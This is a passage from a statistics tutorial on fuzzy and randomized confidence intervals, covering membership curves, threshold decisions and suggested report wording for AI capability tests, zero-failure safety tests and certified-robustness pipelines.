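Seeds, beacons and the order of the results can each be used to choose a single value of u. Geyer and Meeden (2005), in *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values*, proposed instead reporting what every possible draw would give. Their fuzzy interval is a curve that shows, for each possible pass rate, the fraction of draws whose interval would contain it. Two analysts with the same count get the same curve, so neither can search for a seed that gives a preferred interval.

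### The curve for four passes out of ten

The height of the curve at a given rate is called the rate's membership. The core of a fuzzy interval is the set of rates with a membership of 100%, meaning those inside every possible interval. The support is the set of rates inside at least one possible interval.

Alan Agresti and Anna Gottard, who commented on the 2005 paper, built the curve from Stevens intervals. For four passes in ten tests at the 95% level, the core runs from 0.187, the lower endpoint at u = 1, to 0.652, the upper endpoint at u = 0. The support runs from 0.122, the lower endpoint at u = 0, to 0.738, the upper endpoint at u = 1, and is the Clopper–Pearson interval.

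| Pass rate | Membership |
|---|---|
| Below 0.122 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 62% |
| 0.187 to 0.652 | 100% |
| 0.68 | 80% |
| 0.70 | 61% |
| 0.72 | 34% |
| Above 0.738 | 0% |

To find the membership of a rate p, let u run from 0 to 1. The quantity G(p) from the Stevens equations then rises steadily from P(X < x) to P(X ≤ x), and the interval contains p whenever G(p) is between α/2 and 1 − α/2. Membership is the fraction of the rise that falls between those limits:

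$$\psi_x(p) = \frac{\min\{P(X \le x),\,1-\alpha/2\} - \max\{P(X < x),\,\alpha/2\}}{P(X = x)}$$

or zero if the numerator is negative. At p = 0.70, G rises from 0.0106 to 0.0473. The part above 0.025 has length 0.0223, which is 60.8% of the total. In Python:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom

def membership(p, x, n, alpha=0.05):
    low, high = binom.cdf(x - 1, n, p), binom.cdf(x, n, p)
    inside = min(high, 1 - alpha / 2) - max(low, alpha / 2)
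    return max(inside, 0) / binom.pmf(x, n, p)
```

The same curve also gives the mid-p interval. This interval uses u = 1/2, so it consists of the rates with a membership of at least 50%, here 0.142 to 0.709.

Geyer and Meeden's own curve is slightly different because they started from the most powerful unbiased test, the one behind Blyth and Hutchinson's interval. *FRCI* (2026), which describes an R package for fuzzy and randomised intervals, explains that a rate's membership on this curve is one minus the probability that the randomised test rejects that rate. For a rate of 0.70 after four passes, this gives 66% instead of 61%. *A Fuzzy Approach for Randomized Confidence Intervals* (2025) adds a third version, built around a reference rate. If the count is far from what the reference rate predicts, the curve covers only rates on one side of the reference rate. A report with a fuzzy interval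 therefore has to name the version it uses.

### Why the average membership is 95%

In the earlier proof of exact coverage, each count x has its own segment of the line from 0 to 1, running from P(X < x) to P(X ≤ x). Multiplying its length by the membership of the true rate gives the length of the part between α/2 and 1 − α/2. The segments cover the whole line without overlapping, so the sum over all counts is

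$$\sum_{x=0}^{n} P(X = x \mid p)\,\psi_x(p) = (1-\alpha/2) - \alpha/2 = 1-\alpha$$

In the earlier example of ten tests and a true rate of 0.30, the membership for each count is the share of draws listed for it. The Clopper–Pearson interval in effect rounds the partial memberships for zero and six passes up to 100%, so its coverage at that rate is 98.9%.

### Partial credit and its critics

Berger and Casella had called disagreement between analysts a fatal flaw. A fuzzy interval removes that disagreement by reporting a curve, but they still objected that it makes the answer harder for users to understand without improving the inference.

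An ordinary interval is either right or wrong about the true rate, but a fuzzy interval can earn partial credit. If it gives the true rate a membership of 60.8%, it scores 0.608, and the average score over many evaluations is exactly 0.95. With four passes, 0.70 is a borderline value, which a hard endpoint does not show.

Partial credit makes the coverage exact but adds no evidence, because anyone can compute the whole curve from x and n. A developer must also either release a system or not, and partial credit of 60.8% doesn't settle which. Berger and Casella are therefore right that the inference is no better for someone who needs a decision. Their objection is weaker for a reader who only wants to know whether a conclusion depends on how much of the observed count's probability the analyst included, because the curve shows this directly.

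Agresti and Gottard preferred the mid-p interval, which gives the reader two endpoints without a draw. Gelman (2005), in *Fuzzy and Bayesian p-Values and u-Values*, could imagine a standard practice of reporting an approximate interval and supplementing it with a fuzzy one. He thought the fuzzy methods were most useful as a backup.

The case for the curve is stronger when an analysis cannot avoid a random step. *Conditional As-If Analyses in Randomized Experiments* (2020) develops a method in which each random draw gives a different interval for a treatment's effect. The paper combines these into a fuzzy interval, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single draw.

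Readers may also mistake membership for the probability that a rate is the true one. After four passes in ten, rates of 0.19 and 0.40 both have a membership of 100%, although four passes are over three times as probable at 0.40 as at 0.19. Gelman points out that fuzzy and Bayesian intervals coincide only in special cases.

### How people read fading error bars

The obvious way to draw a fuzzy interval is a bar that is solid across the core and fades to nothing at the ends of the support. The closest evidence on how people would read such a bar comes from gradient plots, but the fading in those plots shows intervals at several confidence levels. In a fuzzy interval, the fading shows the share of draws whose interval includes each value, at a single confidence level.

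Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, tested gradient plots, which are solid across the 95% interval and fade beyond it. They asked 96 people recruited online whether a real outcome, such as an election result, would be above or below a marked value. People followed the sensible strategy of trusting the sample average in 88.5% of trials with gradient plots, 87.4% with box plots, and 83.2% with bar charts that had error bars. Because box plots have hard ends and did almost as well as gradient plots, most of the improvement probably came from removing the bar.

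Fading may do more to prevent all-or-nothing judgements. Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, showed 113 researchers made-up results and asked how confident they were of an effect. As the p-value went from 0.04 to 0.06, estimated confidence on a 0-to-1 scale fell by 0.29 with ordinary intervals but only 0.15 with gradient plots. The drop was largest among researchers in statistics and machine learning, who are a large part of the audience for AI evaluations. In a second experiment, where 37 researchers compared two groups, the type of plot made much less difference.

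Not all the evidence favours new plots. In *Variable Biases*, scientists judging whether two datasets differed significantly did best overall with bar plots, ahead of dot, box, violin and density plots.

Readers also struggle to read exact values from shading. Correll and Gleicher note that people may distinguish only a few levels of transparency, and see this as an advantage because it discourages false precision. But a reader of a fuzzy interval may need to tell 61% from 80%. Some of the researchers Helske and colleagues studied could not easily see where the 95% interval ended. In that study's second experiment, the most popular design was a violin plot with visible steps.

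According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the evalstats software already draws every result as four nested intervals, at 68%, 90%, 95% and 99%, with opacity decreasing in steps. It omits the dot at the estimate because a dot encourages all-or-nothing readings. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo proposed a different scheme, with solid colour up to the 95% limits, 20% opacity at the 99% limits and 2% at the 99.9% limits. The same shade can therefore mean different things in two plots by the same person, so every such plot needs a legend.

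A plotted fuzzy interval needs its numbers printed as well, because its fading edges can be too narrow to see. With 500 passes in 1,000 tests, each edge would be about 0.001 wide on a bar about 0.06 wide.

### Decisions against a threshold

When a report compares a system with a requirement, the most useful point on the curve is the threshold itself. The evaluator can report the fraction of draws that would exclude it. For a one-sided upper bound on a failure rate and a limit p₀, this is

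$$\frac{\alpha - P(X < x \mid p_0)}{P(X = x \mid p_0)}$$

with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. For a lower bound on a pass rate, P(X > x) replaces P(X < x).

The ice-pouring robot tested by Vincent and colleagues succeeded in 38 of 50 runs. If the required success rate had been 65%, the robot's 95% Stevens lower bound would have met it on 49% of draws. An engineer who reads "49% of draws" knows that the result is close to a coin toss, but couldn't tell that from a single bound of 0.641 or 0.660.

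*AICO* reports its tests of input features in a similar way. Its p-value is random, but given the data it is uniformly distributed between two fixed limits, and the upper limit is the conventional p-value. The feature is significant on every draw if both limits are below 5%, and on none if both are above. If 5% lies between the limits, *AICO* allows a draw, but adds that "there is often no need to force a decision".

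For the robot, the limits are 0.034 and 0.066. For a system with no failures in 100 tests and a limit of 1%, they are 0 and 0.366, and 5% is 13.7% of the way between them. Printing the limits is better than printing only that fraction, because readers can then apply their own error rate or adjust for several tests. With 20 systems, for example, a Bonferroni correction lowers the error rate from 5% to 0.25%, and the fraction falls from 13.7% to 0.7%.

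The fraction is not the probability that the system meets the requirement. Even with no tests at all, 5% of draws exclude any given limit:

| Tests, all without a failure | Draws that exclude a failure rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 100 | 13.7% |
| 200 | 37.3% |
| 250 | 61.7% |
| 299 | 100% |

*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) divides the degree of exclusion by α to give an e-value. This scale has a more natural starting point, because the e-value is 1 when there are no tests, which means no evidence. An e-value of e excludes the rate at an error level of 1/e. A hundred tests without a failure give 0.137/0.05, or 2.7, so they exclude a failure rate of 1% only at an error level of 37%. E-values from independent evaluations can be multiplied. Two laboratories that each see no failures in 100 tests have a combined e-value of 7.5, the same as one laboratory that sees no failures in 200 tests.

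If someone must answer yes or no, the plan has to state the rule before testing begins. Three rules are available:

| The system passes if the interval excludes the limit on | Equivalent method | Chance of passing a system that is exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every draw | Clopper–Pearson | At most 5% |
| At least half of draws | Mid-p | Below 10% |
| The one draw fixed by the plan | Stevens | Exactly 5% |

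For a decision about safety, it is sensible to require that a system pass on every possible draw. The other two rules pass some systems on evidence that a stricter reader would reject, and the Stevens rule can give different results to systems with identical records. The robot would fail a 65% requirement under the every-draw rule. It would also narrowly fail under the mid-p rule, with a mid-p value of 0.0502.

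Not meeting the "every draw" rule does not show that a system is unsafe. The report should state that the tests did not establish the required rate, and how many tests would have been enough, which for a limit of 1% is 299 without a failure.

The plan should also fix the number of tests. One failure in 473 tests also gives a Clopper–Pearson bound just below 1%, so an evaluator who sees one failure in 299 may be tempted to run 174 more. If evaluators did this, a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time.

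### Wording for a 10-item capability test

The Stevens lines in the next three tables use u = 0.7739560486, the first value from NumPy's current generator with seed 42, so that readers can recompute them. A real report would take u from a committed beacon value. R stands for the beacon round and H for the hash of the published plan.

| Method | Line to print |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | Passed 4 of 10. 95% Clopper–Pearson interval: 12.2% to 73.8%. Coverage is at least 95%. |
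| Mid-p | Passed 4 of 10. 95% mid-p interval: 14.2% to 70.9%. Coverage is approximate. |
| Stevens | Passed 4 of 10. 95% Stevens interval: 16.2% to 72.7%. u = 0.7739560486, from round R and plan H; u multiplies P(X = 4) in the equation for the upper endpoint. |
| Fuzzy | Passed 4 of 10. 95% fuzzy Stevens interval: all draws include 18.7% to 65.2%; no draw includes rates outside 12.2% to 73.8%. |

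All four lines show that ten items provide little information. If the items are multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing would give a pass rate of 25%, which is inside the core, so no draw could show that the system does better than guessing.

A reader should check:

- whether the ten results come from ten separate items, since five items attempted twice are not ten independent tests;
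- whether the printed count and method reproduce the endpoints;
- for a Stevens interval, whether the width is between about 0.53 and 0.57, because a width outside that range means that the analyst used different draws for the two endpoints or another formula;
- whether the report's conclusion also holds for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

### Wording for a zero-failure safety test

Here the system has no failures in 100 tests, and the requirement is a failure rate below 1%.

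| Method | Line to print |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | No failures in 100 tests. One-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate: 2.95%. The tests do not establish a rate below 1%. |
| Mid-p | No failures in 100 tests. Approximate one-sided 95% upper bound: 2.28%. Actual coverage can be as low as 90%. |
| Stevens | No failures in 100 tests. One-sided 95% Stevens upper bound: 2.70%. u = 0.7739560486, from round R and plan H. Possible range over all draws: 0 to 2.95%. |
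| Fuzzy | No failures in 100 tests. At the one-sided 95% level, 13.7% of draws exclude a failure rate of 1%, and all draws exclude rates above 2.95%. |

One draw in twenty gives a bound of zero, so the core, the set of rates inside every possible interval, contains only zero. The fuzzy line therefore gives points on the curve instead. Membership, the share of draws whose interval includes a given rate, is just under 95% for rates slightly above zero, 86% at 1% and 62% at 2%.

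The Stevens line includes the possible range because a reader who sees only 2.70% cannot tell that the same data could have produced a bound of zero.

The reader's checks are different from those for a capability test, since a single failure matters so much:

- How many runs did the evaluator discard as invalid? If one of them was really a failure, the Clopper–Pearson bound rises from 2.95% to 4.66%.
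- How many failures does the grader miss? If it catches only 80% of them, a bound of 2.95% on detected failures means 3.7% for all failures.
- Is the bound one-sided? The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 3.62%.
- Is the bound below 2.28%? With no failures in 100 tests, a Stevens bound that low requires a draw below 1/2, so the reader should ask for proof that the evaluator committed to the draw in advance.

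### Wording for a pipeline that issues thousands of certificates

Suppose a pipeline uses randomised smoothing on 10,000 images. It labels 100 noisy copies of each image and allows an error rate of 0.1% per certificate. For an image whose 100 labels all match, with noise of standard deviation σ, the certificate would read:

| Method | Line to print |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 100 of 100 labels match. Certified radius: 1.50σ. Error rate at most 0.1%. |
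| Mid-p | 100 of 100 labels match. Approximate radius: 1.55σ. Error rate below 0.2%. |
| Stevens | 100 of 100 labels match. Certified radius: 1.62σ. Error rate 0.1%. u = 0.7739560486, from round R, plan H and this image's label. |
| Fuzzy | 100 of 100 labels match. All draws certify 1.50σ; 28% of draws certify 1.60σ. |

The fuzzy version is more useful for the whole pipeline than for one image. If 4,000 images each have 100 matching labels and no other image could reach 1.60σ, the Stevens method would certify about 1,121 of them at that radius, though the actual number would typically differ by about 28, depending on the draws. The pipeline can add up the fractions and publish 1,121 as an expected total without drawing anything.

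That total is no use to someone who relies on the certificate for a particular image. All 4,000 images have the same evidence, and a random number would determine which 28% of them qualify. If the number of noisy copies per image were fixed in advance at 123, the Clopper–Pearson method would certify 1.60σ for every image whose labels all match.

For certificates from Stevens draws, a reader should check the following:

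- Each image needs its own draw, from a label fixed in the plan. About 1,000 of the 10,000 published values of u should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1.
- The report should give the number of images that the pipeline tried to certify, including those it rejected. Up to ten false certificates are expected among 10,000 attempts. If only 500 images receive a certificate, all ten could be among them, which would be 2%.
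- The largest certificates deserve the least trust. Among the 4,000 images with matching labels, about 40 would receive a radius above 2σ purely because of their draws, and about four would receive an unlimited one. Anyone who sorts the list by radius will find these at the top.
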